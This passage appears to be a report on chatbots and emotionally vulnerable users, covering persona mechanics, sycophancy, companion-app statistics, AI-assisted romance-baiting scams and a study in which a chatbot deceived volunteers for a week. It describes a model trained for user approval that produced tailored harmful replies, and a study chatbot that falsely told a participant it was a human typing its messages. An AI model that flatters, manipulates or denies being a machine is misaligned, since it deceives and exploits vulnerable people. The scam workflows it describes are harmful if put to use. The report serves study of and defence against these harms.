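# Chatbots and emotionally vulnerable users: romance scams, flattering personas and companion apps

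## Why people confide in chatbots, and what separates help from exploitation

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a language model, a system that generates text after being trained on very large amounts of it. Some, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general assistants that people use for work and recipes as well as to talk about their lives. Others, such as Replika, are companion apps, which their makers sell as a friend, partner or confidant. People tell both kinds things they tell nobody else. This often seems to do them some good, but it also makes them vulnerable to whoever runs the chatbot, whose interests may have little to do with theirs.

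Emotionally vulnerable users have the most at stake. They include people who are lonely, bereaved or in acute distress, people with dementia or another cognitive impairment, and adolescents. Vulnerability can be temporary. Someone who would normally ignore a flattering stranger may answer one in the months after a divorce or a funeral, and be hard to fool again a year later. A company therefore needs to keep checking for vulnerable users after sign-up.

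### How a chatbot keeps up a persona

A persona is the name, backstory and manner that a chatbot presents. The underlying language model retains nothing between messages. The character seems steady because the surrounding software resends the text the model needs to produce it at every turn.

The text a chatbot's model receives begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that the user does not see. It might give the character a name, a job, a sense of humour and a list of subjects to avoid. The conversation so far comes next. When the user sends a message, the software adds it to the transcript and submits the whole text again, and the model writes a continuation that fits. If the character mentioned a sister an hour ago, that mention is still in the transcript, and the next reply will probably be consistent with it.

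Transcripts eventually become too long for a model to take in at once, so many products add a stored memory. A separate program saves facts about the user (a dog's name, the date of an operation) and inserts the relevant ones into later conversations. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, attribute the continuity of current systems to this combination of conversation history and external memory. Companion apps add much more. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular apps and found characters with jobs, home cities and photo galleries. Replika's character lives in a room that the user can decorate and has a "diary", which adds to the illusion that the character carries on while the app is closed.

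Developers train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, from paid raters or thumbs-up buttons, to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. This mostly makes the models more useful. But a rating reflects how a reply felt at the time, not necessarily whether it helped, and agreement tends to feel good. The resulting habit of excessive praise and validation is called sycophancy.

In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described experiments at Berkeley in which researchers took a safety-trained model and trained it further to earn thumbs-up from users. Its ratings rose, but very rarely it also produced harmful replies. Carroll's example was a user whose methamphetamine addiction was recorded in the chatbot's memory. A chatbot can use the same memory to ask after someone's recovery or to tailor a harmful reply to them. The experiments were laboratory demonstrations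 on 2024 models and do not estimate how often commercial products behave this way.

### Why people bond with a program

People confided in chatbots long before companion apps existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the first well-known chatbot in the mid-1960s. His paper *ELIZA* (1966) explains that the program scanned each typed sentence for keywords and chose the one with the highest rank. The largest dictionary he had tried held about fifty keywords. A rule attached to the keyword cut the sentence into parts and reassembled them. Given "It seems that you hate me", the rule looked for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It kept "hate" and put it into a stock frame to produce "What makes you think I hate you". ELIZA saved some fragments of what the user typed and discarded the rest. When it found no keyword, it brought back one of those fragments or printed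 a filler such as "Please go on".

Weizenbaum's main script for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly act as though they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the reply has a purpose. The speaker supplies the insight the listener lacks and comes away feeling understood. It was very hard to convince some of Weizenbaum's subjects that ELIZA was not human.

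IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that users still felt close to the program after Weizenbaum had explained how it worked. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. These are anecdotes from one laboratory, with no count of how many users reacted this way.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give a reasonable explanation of why people might sense a mind in a chatbot even when they know it is a computer. Until recently, almost all fluent, responsive language came from people, so readers infer a mind behind it by habit. Freire and colleagues compare the effect to seeing a face in a cloud. They also discuss the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who argue that the illusion of a mind fades quickly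 when people use ELIZA but not when they use a modern model. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance may make the illusion stronger.

Modern chatbots are also patient, answer within seconds at three in the morning, and pick up the detail that mattered. Human friendships deepen as each side reveals a little more, and Nguyen and colleagues note that relationships with companion chatbots often develop in the same way. But the self-disclosure only looks mutual. Only the user is risking anything, because the chatbot's confessions are part of its persona and there is nobody behind them who could be embarrassed.

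In May 2026 Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use general assistants for social, emotional or personal purposes. 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person, and 39% that it understands them better than most people do. The same share tell it things they would not tell other people. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the full report, adds that 73% say they are open and honest with AI, although only 31% have much trust that the conversations stay private. Freedom from human judgement seems to matter more than secrecy, since only 17% say they often or sometimes feel judged after a conversation. One respondent wrote that AI does not care about them, "though it is good at making me feel like it does."

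### How many people do this

Estimates of how many people confide in chatbots depend heavily on what surveys ask. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts use for emotional support or advice at 10% and use for companionship at 4%. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that the share using chatbots for emotional support falls from 20% at ages 18 to 29 to 2% at 65 and over.

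The Elon researchers arrived at a much higher figure, 27% of adult internet users, because they counted anyone who had used an assistant in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. The two surveys are closer on narrower questions. Of the 27%, about 31% consider their chatbot a friend, or about 8% of all adult internet users. Of the same group, 11% would rather talk to AI than to friends or family, or about 3% of all adult internet users, which is not far from Pew's figure for companionship.

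Figures for teenagers vary just as much. Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 33% used one for social purposes, including friendship and conversation practice. Nguyen and colleagues cite another survey in which 12% of US teenagers used chatbots for emotional support. Rauh and colleagues also cite a global figure from June 2025 of 70.5% for emotional use of AI. That is so far from Pew's 10% that the two surveys almost certainly measured different behaviour.

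Rauh and colleagues report 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. Some have tens of millions of users, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For ChatGPT, a general assistant, the report cites OpenAI's estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment and about 0.07% show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, these small shares amount to roughly a million people and 490,000 people respectively.

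### Measuring loneliness and dependence

Researchers usually measure loneliness by questionnaire. The most common one, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, has 20 items on experiences such as lacking companionship or feeling left out. Respondents rate how often each applies from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. Large surveys often use a three-item version. Both versions mostly avoid the word "lonely", which some people are reluctant to apply to themselves.

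Dependence is harder to define, and studies measure it differently. Here, emotional dependence means reliance on a chatbot for comfort that persists despite harm or causes distress when the chatbot is unavailable. The LLM-D12 questionnaire separates dependence on a chatbot for tasks from dependence on it as a relationship. Bengio and colleagues use a clinical description that includes craving, submission and self-deception, which is a demanding standard.

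Nguyen and colleagues looked for overreliance and harm in transcripts rather than questionnaires. They read 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding story-based role play. They found at least one behaviour related to overreliance, such as seeking support repeatedly or deferring to the chatbot's judgement, in 63.2% of the conversations, and observable harm in 10.5%. Separating the two measures is useful because a person can rely heavily on a chatbot without being harmed. The sample is limited because donors chose to take part. Also, among the wider group of donors whose records had usable timestamps, the median history covered about a tenth of a day, which is very little time to see dependence develop.

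Several studies that Bengio and colleagues review find that heavy users of companion apps are lonelier, but this does not show that the apps caused the loneliness. Heavy use might crowd out friends, lonely people might turn to chatbots more often, or a third factor might cause both. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use. One respondent to the Elon survey lives "a very isolated life due to my health conditions" and relies on AI for social needs. That person's data would strengthen a correlation between heavy use and loneliness, even though the illness came first. More than one explanation can also be true, with loneliness leading to use and use deepening loneliness. To separate the explanations, researchers have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, and follow both groups.

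### When influence becomes manipulation

A chatbot that comforts someone is influencing them, so influence alone isn't exploitation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, sorts the possible meanings of manipulation along four axes but doesn't settle on one definition.

Incentives are present when something, such as a training signal, rewards the system for changing the user. Intent is present when the system behaves as though it were planning how to bring about that change. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the scheme to European law, stresses that intent in this sense does not require a machine to reason as people do. The criterion is meant to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident. Covertness is the degree to which the user fails to notice the influence or its purpose. Harm means that the user ends up worse off.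 Ordinary persuasion offers reasons that the listener can inspect, while coercion uses pressure that the victim can usually see.

The main dispute is whether manipulation has to be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* objects that plenty of clear cases are not covert. That objection seems right for chatbots and vulnerable users, because a person can recognise a guilt trip while it is happening and still give in to it. Covertness is better treated as strong evidence of manipulation than as a requirement.

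Intent poses a different problem because outsiders can rarely observe it in a model or a company, though they can observe the product. Four questions follow from the axes and suit the evidence available in real cases.

- Does the user know that the partner is a machine? This is the crudest test of covertness. ELIZA's users suggest that a yes does not settle much, since people bond with programs they know to be programs. A no is serious.
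- Who gains, and does the user know it? Gain alone proves little, because therapists also charge. In a romance-baiting scam, where a criminal builds an affectionate bond over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment, the whole relationship exists for the sake of the gain.
- Does the product make leaving easy or hard? This stands in for intent. Obstacles that appear just when a user tries to go are difficult to explain as accidents, particularly if they recur.
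- What happens when the user is in distress? Here the potential harm is greatest, and a reply that merely pleases can be the wrong one.

The last question is hard to answer even for a well-meaning company. Another respondent to the Elon survey described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". A crisis protocol, the set procedure a product follows when someone expresses such thoughts, is a form of action, so a clumsy one could drive away the people it is meant to help.

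## How scam operations use language models, and what victims suffer

Romance-baiting scammers rob people by giving them the same patient, affectionate attention that draws people to chatbots. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia were running these scams on an industrial scale before language models were good enough to help. The groups trafficked many of their workers. They gave workers scripts, quotas and other people's photographs, and since 2024 the workers have also had ChatGPT.

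### Contact, trust-building and extraction

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides a romance-baiting scam into contact, trust-building and extraction. Low-level workers make contact by messaging strangers in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number, or by approaching people on dating apps and social media. They use the first few conversations to sort their targets. A Malaysian trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to find out each person's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience before the team decided whether to continue.

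The teams want people who have money and seem easy to manipulate because they are lonely, eager to connect, quick to reply and not sceptical. They drop people who have little money, rarely answer or keep expressing doubts, because building trust takes a lot of work. Voicing doubts in the first few days is therefore probably good protection, even for someone who can't say exactly what is wrong. Workers encourage the remaining targets to move to a private messaging app, where the dating or social media company can no longer spot the fraud.

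Low-level workers spend weeks or months building a target's trust. They message every day, claim to share the target's interests and play a persona who is usually attractive, wealthy and self-made. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The job suited the scam because few men would ask about the details, and a woman with her own income would not seem to be after their money. Workers bring up investing gradually, as advice from someone who has done well. They sometimes agree to a short video call and use face-swapping software or a stand-in, so a video call is weak evidence of who the target is talking to.

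Once the target trusts the persona, senior staff take over. They steer the target to a fake trading platform that displays impressive gains. They often allow a small withdrawal of real money, so a small successful withdrawal is no evidence that a platform is genuine. Then they press for larger and more urgent investments. When the target tries to take the money out, the staff cite a fee, a frozen account or a "system error" as a reason to pay more. A demand for payment before a withdrawal is a strong sign of fraud.

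Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, found much the same stages in 26 scam operation manuals, which they collected from public Telegram channels that operate mainly in Chinese. They matched the manuals' instructions to seven theories from psychology and communication research. One, social penetration theory, concerns gradual self-disclosure, which a worker with an invented life story can fake as easily as a chatbot can. Another, self-determination theory, concerns people's needs for competence, independence and connection. A persona who is both a romantic partner and an investment mentor appeals to more than one of those needs.

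The theories are the researchers' interpretation, and the manuals show what managers teach, not whether it works. But the manuals fit Asyalı and colleagues' view that these scams exploit ordinary human tendencies and that falling for one is not a personal failure.

### What insiders say about language models

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 held more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, compound manager, money launderer and AI specialist. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and spoke only to those who were physically safe and stable enough to take part. For safety, they took notes instead of recording. Interviewing people found this way is a good way to learn how the operations work,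 but it can't give reliable percentages for the whole industry.

The paper's best-known number comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, where 87%, or roughly 260 people, worked on contact and trust-building. The other 13% handled extraction, management, money laundering and technical work. Gressel and colleagues reconstructed this from insiders' accounts, including floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and human resources staff confirmed the staffing data. They present 87% in the abstract as a share of scam labour in general, but data from one division can't establish that. The division of roles is better supported, since insiders consistently said that low-level workers handle contact and trust-building and then pass the target upwards.

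From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period reported daily use of ChatGPT. Managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. At least three quarters described language tools as routine, with three main uses:

- translating messages in both directions, so that one worker can target people in several languages
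- rewriting rough drafts in a particular tone, such as that of an upper-class professional
- drafting replies from the victim's messages, which the worker pastes in

When drafting replies, the worker does by hand the copying that a chatbot's software normally does.

More ambitious uses were less common. Fewer than 35% of the 34 insiders described pilots in which a model varied the opening messages, managers shared collections of successful instructions, or one worker used a model to keep several conversations going at once. None reported an operation that had fully automated trust-building. They said the main obstacle was that trafficked labour still cost less than access to a model. Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as models get cheaper and police raids make large compounds riskier to run. They also ran a week-long experiment to test whether a model could do the workers' job.

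They expect people to keep doing the extraction for longer. It is short, and one mistake can waste weeks of work, so the groups reserve it for their most skilled staff. These staff have to improvise when a victim resists, while also managing the fake platform and moving the stolen money. Automating it would also save less, since so few people do this work.

### What journalists and OpenAI found

Leaked files give a similar picture from inside the compounds. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press report from a joint investigation with the documentary series Frontline, describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each target fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles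 while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month.

Being targeted does not necessarily mean losing money. At 50,000 targets a month, or about 1,700 a day, most of these people can have received only a few messages. The figure is better evidence of how easily an operation can search for the few who will respond than of how many people it defrauds. Those it found were mostly not rich, and included a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a security guard in Poland.

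Koorimannil used software built on American AI models. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* identifies two suites of such software, in which ChatGPT was the most prominent model and Google's Gemini had a smaller role. The security nonprofit C4ADS (2026) examined the source code. One suite translates over 100 languages and includes a role-play chatbot that users can load with specialist knowledge, which may let workers with little education pass as experts. The other manages conversations on 15 platforms, generates automated replies and helps workers pass targets to one another.

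Blockchain analysis for the investigation found that scammers who bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars. The analysis can't show how much they would have made without AI, and the software also has legitimate uses. According to the Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, reporters for the wider investigation used tens of thousands of leaked files and interviewed 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries. They found no evidence that the technology companies had broken the law. OpenAI banned three accounts after the reporters shared their information.

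OpenAI has a different view of these operations because scammers type their working notes into ChatGPT. Its *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that mostly translated chats. The group often targeted men over 40 in medical professions by replying to posts about golf. Many attempts failed, and some targets recognised the scam and said so. By October 2025 the company had found more elaborate schemes, including an investment chat group in which the scammers had written every participant's lines. But OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) concludes that most groups were fitting AI into methods they already used. It also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that comparison, which doesn't measure how much money was at stake on either side.

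The most automated case is Klub Romantis, a fake dating agency described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men with a taste for luxury led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent the men to Telegram, where human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside automated replies. A "mentor" then pressed them to complete "missions" that required increasingly large payments. Finally, the scammers demanded invented fees, which they called the "kill", and blocked each victim when he had nothing left to send.

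Klub Romantis sold access to women rather than investments, so it was not strictly romance-baiting. But its division of labour matches what insiders told Gressel and colleagues, with software doing much of the early work and people involved when money changed hands. OpenAI thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but the evidence comes mainly from the scammers' own messages, and the company could not verify it. OpenAI also suggests that targeted advertising was a key reason people responded, which seems plausible because a chatbot can't persuade people until they start talking to it.

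### Who sends the messages

Many of the people typing the messages are victims of the same criminal groups. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, says a recruitment agency promised him a customer service job in Bangkok. Kidnappers seized him when he landed and took him to a compound on the Myanmar border, where armed men held him for four months. Workers told Gressel and colleagues about threats of violence for missed quotas and about debts that managers inflated to stop anyone leaving, in one case by billing a worker for "breathing seaside air".

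OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) found traces of the same system in ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a network around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. Users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts. The network also used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs with free flights and meals. One of the software suites C4ADS examined uses AI models to report on employees' behaviour and to track the mood of targets' replies, probably to check whether workers are meeting their quotas.

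No one knows how many operators work under coercion. Gressel and colleagues found many of their interviewees through charities that help trafficking survivors, so willing scammers are probably underrepresented. Some scammers do work willingly, though. OpenAI found users in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

### What victims lose

Official figures on romance scam losses vary, even for the same year and agency. *'I want to cry, I want to vomit'*, an Associated Press report (Linderman, 2026), cites Federal Trade Commission data in which more than 49,000 Americans reported losing $1.3 billion in 2025. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) gives over 70,000 reports and $1.47 billion. The higher total may be more complete, since Linderman describes her data as what was available and says the true increase on 2024 was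 probably larger than the 14% it shows.

Both totals probably leave out much of the losses from romance-baiting, because a victim who loses money on a fake trading platform may report it as investment fraud. ICIJ's figures imply an average loss of about $21,000 per report, whereas Asyalı and colleagues cite an average of $155,117 for victims of romance-baiting scams. They also cite an FBI figure of $9 billion in reported losses to cryptocurrency fraud in 2024. Many victims never report anything. ABC News reports that the Federal Trade Commission estimates Americans lost nearly $200 billion to scams of all kinds in 2024.

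Victims often find losing the relationship harder than losing the money. A widow told AARP, the American organisation for older people, that she had lost the love of a man she thought was real, the family she expected to have and her idea of the future, and that this was "much harder to deal with than losing the money." Friends may not see this as grief, because the man never existed. Ally Armeson, who runs the support organisation FightCybercrime.org, told Linderman that these victims "can't even mourn" the person who gave them purpose.

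Studies confirm that victims' distress is real but give little evidence of how common each form of it is. *Psychological and Financial Harms*, an AI-assisted research summary from the Romance Scam Research Center, covers several kinds of study. In a 2013 statistical comparison by Buchanan and Whitty, people who had lost money reported a greater emotional impact, but some who had lost nothing were also very distressed, which suggests that the betrayal itself does harm. A 2026 systematic review by Bai and colleagues found that fraud victims reported anxiety, depression, shame, self-blame and a poorer quality of life. The review pooled many types of fraud, so it doesn't show how often romance fraud in particular leads to depression. In interviews by Cazanis and colleagues in 2025, victims' friends and relatives described distress and financial losses of their own, often while the victim was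 still in contact with the scammer.

Shame makes it harder for victims to get help. For *Hello, is this Anna?*, Oak and Shafiq (2025) interviewed 26 victims of romance-baiting, all of whom had to show evidence of the scam. Many had hesitated to report it because they feared ridicule, and those who did go to the police generally got no meaningful help. The common name "pig butchering" added to their shame because it compares victims to animals fattened for slaughter.

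Some victims become suicidal. Armeson has worked with 880 victims of online crime, many of them caught in romance scams, and told Linderman that many had considered suicide. People who seek out a support organisation are probably in more distress than most victims, so this doesn't show how common suicidal thoughts are among victims overall. The risk is still a good reason for banks, police and relatives to ask victims how they are coping as well as how much money they lost.

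### Does loneliness make people easier to defraud?

Scammers evidently think lonely people are easier to deceive, since they screen for loneliness. But this screening makes it harder to tell whether they are right. If operators drop targets who seem content and keep those who seem lonely, their victims will be lonelier than average even if loneliness doesn't impair judgement. The scam also isolates people, so loneliness measured afterwards may be a result of the scam.

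The evidence on other risk factors is mixed too. Oak and Shafiq cite earlier work that links romance-baiting to low self-esteem, and online scams in general to low self-control. Kathy Stokes, who directs fraud prevention programmes at AARP, says criminals exploit dementia in every way they can once they recognise it. But AARP notes that people with no cognitive impairment fall for scams every day. Cezary Podkul, an investigative reporter who has interviewed victims who lost over a million dollars, told PBS that anyone can fall for these scams.

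The victims Oak and Shafiq interviewed were between 27 and 68 years old, with an average age of 48. Four in five were men, most had a degree and more than half worked full time. This suggests that the typical victim isn't necessarily an elderly widow, but the researchers recruited through X, mailing lists and Reddit, which probably brought in more educated men than a random sample would. Linderman does not break the official losses down by age, so her figures can't be used to correct for this.

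Loneliness probably raises the risk, because a lonely person values the scammer's attention more. None of this evidence shows how much the risk rises. A recent loss or upheaval may matter as much as a lasting trait, which would explain why some victims are capable people with no history of being fooled.

### Why some victims stay after learning the truth

Jean Booth, the main subject of Linderman's report, was 43, newly divorced and out of work when a man calling himself Donnie messaged her on the dating site Match in January 2025. He said he was a soldier overseas with a small daughter. Over 237 days and 10,449 messages, she sent him more than $90,000. Donnie asked for money for emergencies and never mentioned an investment, so this was a traditional romance scam. Another woman who had exchanged messages with him called him a bot, but Linderman does not establish whether a language model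 wrote any of his messages. The case is useful because the Associated Press followed Booth for a year and reviewed the conversation, which shows what she knew at each point.

She suspected the truth early. After about a month, when Donnie first asked for money, she told him he had done everything people had warned her about and that part of her had known all along. He berated her for doubting him. Two days later she apologised and sent $7,800.

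The scammer could also explain away almost any evidence against the persona. A background check found hardly any trace of Donnie, which reassured her, because he had told her that special forces soldiers had to hide their identities. In April an image search led her to the Facebook page of a couple whose photographs he had been using. He replied that someone had stolen his pictures. By then she was counting on moving into his house and had nowhere else to live from the first of May. Accepting that he was a fraud would have meant losing a home as well as a partner, and she sent him another $9,000.

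Her friends and sisters were right about Donnie, but some of their warnings probably helped him. She asked him whether he knew how hard it was to hear "how stupid you are for loving someone you met on the internet". He told her that these were the people who had supported her unhappy marriage, and she began to avoid them. Even after she drove to another victim's flat and compared stories with her, neither woman blocked him immediately. She joined a support group for romance scam victims but still texted him goodnight after the first meeting.

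Armeson compares such victims to prisoners in a desert who can see the bars but find the emptiness outside worse. The comparison explains Booth's behaviour better than ignorance does. Proof that Donnie was fake took away a reason to believe him but didn't replace anything he gave her. One case can't show how common this is, but it suggests relatives should offer company and practical help along with the evidence, and avoid ridicule.

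Donnie pulled away when she had nothing left to send. That autumn she grew close to another man, who had admitted he was a Nigerian posing as an Englishman and had promised never to ask her for money. In October he asked for help to buy stock for a shoe stall, and she sent him $400.

Other criminals deliberately target people who have already been scammed. OpenAI banned a group of accounts that posed as law firms and the FBI's internet crime centre and offered to recover stolen money in return for fees and deposits. The scammers also produced fake confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere, where someone might have recognised the second scam.

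## An experiment on trust: a chatbot against human partners

None of the insiders described a scam operation that left trust-building entirely to a chatbot. Gressel and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could build trust by having volunteers text with a person and a chatbot for a week, without telling them that one partner was a machine. They then measured exploitable trust, meaning trust strong enough that someone will act on a partner's request. They presented the work in August 2026 at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, but the chatbot ran on models current in early 2025.

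### A week with two partners

The volunteers came from the first author's university and its networks. Of the 32 who enrolled in the main study, 10 withdrew. The 22 who finished were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, most with a degree. The researchers told the volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers allowed only text, as in the scam manuals, so nobody could check a partner's face or voice.

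The chatbot ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human partners worked at the university and took part as one of their regular duties, after six hours of training. Both kinds of partner used personas of the opposite sex to the participant and followed a seven-day plan based on scam manuals and victims' chats. The plan began with small talk and moved on to more personal subjects, but the researchers kept all conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for the fake trading platform of a real scam.

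An ethics board approved the deception. The researchers screened volunteers for acute distress, used software to monitor the chats for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and had staff review them twice a day. A serious alert would have ended the session and led to a referral to campus counselling. After the study, the researchers explained the deception and offered to delete participants' data. They recorded no distress incidents and said nobody withdrew because of harm. They had limited the study to a week to reduce the risk of attachment, but one participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

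### What the participants felt and did

At the end, participants answered the same questions about each partner. The chatbot scored higher on overall trust (p = 0.007), meaning that if people trusted the two partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about seven times in a thousand. It also scored significantly higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020). Its scores were higher on reliableness (p = 0.076) and on a scale of trust in online settings (p = 0.085), but neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

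The wording of the questions helps explain this pattern. The emotional trust scale covers whether a partner would want to listen and whether they would use someone's hurt feelings against them. The reliableness scale covers behaviour such as keeping promises and turning up to a meeting, which a partner who only sends texts has little chance to demonstrate in a week. One connection question is about whether the chats made the participant feel less lonely. Since the overall score averages all these scales, it partly measures how good the company was. One participant called the chatbot "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive".

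Gressel and colleagues found a moderate effect of 0.637 for overall trust, in favor of the chatbot. They label the figure r, the usual symbol for a correlation, which would make the effect very large. The p-value and the number of participants show that it must instead be Cohen's d for paired data, the average difference divided by how much the differences vary between people. If the differences follow a bell curve, roughly three in four people would trust the chatbot more than the human. With only 22 participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 (small) to 1.1 (very large).

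The app result is more striking but less certain. Of the 22 participants, 46% (about 10 people) installed the app the chatbot recommended, and 18% (about 4) installed the one the human recommended. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 27% to 65% for the chatbot and from 7% to 39% for the human partners.

Overlapping intervals don't show whether the difference is significant, because the same people received both requests. The right test depends on how many participants installed one app but not the other, which Gressel and colleagues don't report. They call the difference significant without giving a test. Every combination consistent with 10 installations of the chatbot's app and 4 of the human partner's gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the chatbot's. It is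 reasonable to think the chatbot was more persuasive, but a difference of six installations is weak evidence.

### Would the chatbot beat a real scammer?

The human partners were university staff, not scammers. Gressel and colleagues point out that the staff lacked months of practice and the desperation of people working under threat, and conclude that a real operation would probably do better. That may be right, but a trafficked worker juggling more than 100 chats can't give each target much attention, while the staff had training, normal working conditions and no quotas. Scam workers also have ChatGPT now, so the relevant comparison for a criminal group is between a chatbot alone and a worker who uses one.

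Participants also sent the chatbot 70% to 80% of their messages, roughly two to four times as many as they sent the human partner. They may have trusted it more because it was better company, or simply because they spent more time with it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. A criminal group might not care, since a chatbot's unlimited time is one of its main advantages over a worker. But the distinction matters for the claim that models are better at building trust, because a person with a single target and plenty of time might close much of the gap.

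The app requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the chatbot recommended a productivity app. Two days earlier, the chatbot's persona had mentioned helping to improve that app. Some participants may have wanted a productivity app more than a game, or installed it as a favour to someone who had worked on it. A better test would have given both partners the same app and the same reason for suggesting it, or swapped the apps for half the participants.

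The setting probably made people more trusting of both partners. Real targets can ignore a stranger's message, but these participants had agreed to chat every day and received a small payment only if they completed the week and the survey. The partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants may reasonably have assumed that an odd request from a university researcher was safe or part of the study. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would reply to a chatbot in the first place. This is a serious gap, because most of a scam operation's targets never get past the first few messages.

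The results also exclude the 10 people who withdrew, citing a lack of time or interest. A scammer would lose many targets for the same reasons. If none of the 10 would have installed either app, the rates among everyone who enrolled would be about 31% and 13%.

Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat 46% as a forecast of how many people would lose money. They suggest that more vulnerable people could be easier to deceive than their educated volunteers, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The screening for distress may even have excluded some of the people most at risk.

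Some press coverage was less careful. Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) reported that the study "suggests" AI may be able to carry out most of the con more effectively than people. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from a week of platonic chats, though the article presented it as a possibility. The title of Prada's Vice article, *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (2026), is wrong because nobody in the experiment was scammed and none of the human partners was a scammer.

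The best-supported finding is that a chatbot built on early 2025 models kept up a friendship by text for a week with educated adults, and hardly any of them concluded at the time that it was a machine. This finding doesn't depend on the comparison with human partners. For a criminal group, a chatbot that does about as well as human workers for less money would be enough.

### Why people recognised the chatbot afterwards

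When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, even though the deception had worked for a week. Gressel and colleagues think the most likely explanation is hindsight bias: once people knew about the AI, they reinterpreted oddities they had overlooked or explained away. Scam victims often describe something similar.

Hindsight may have helped, but the question was also much easier than the one participants had faced during the week. They were choosing between two partners, so guessing alone would have produced about 11 correct answers. They gave 20, so the chatbot did leave clues. But even a weak clue can be enough when someone already knows that one of the two partners is a machine.

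If endless patience is ten times as likely in a chatbot as in a person, someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a new friend is a machine should raise that to only about 9% after noticing it, and will probably keep chatting. Someone who knows that one of two partners is a machine starts at 50%, and should rise to about 91% after noticing the same patience. These numbers are invented, but they show how unbiased participants could be fooled all week and then answer correctly.

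The announcement may also have revealed which partner was the chatbot by describing it as "an AI designed to build trust". Anyone who had noticed that one partner was unusually warm could have identified it as the chatbot.

During the week, some participants doubted that the chatbot was human, often because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. One asked the chatbot whether it was using AI to write its answers and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects. The chatbot sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and participants accepted its apology for being forgetful. Mistakes like these can make a partner seem more human, so they are not evidence that a person is typing.

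### Asking a chatbot whether it is a machine

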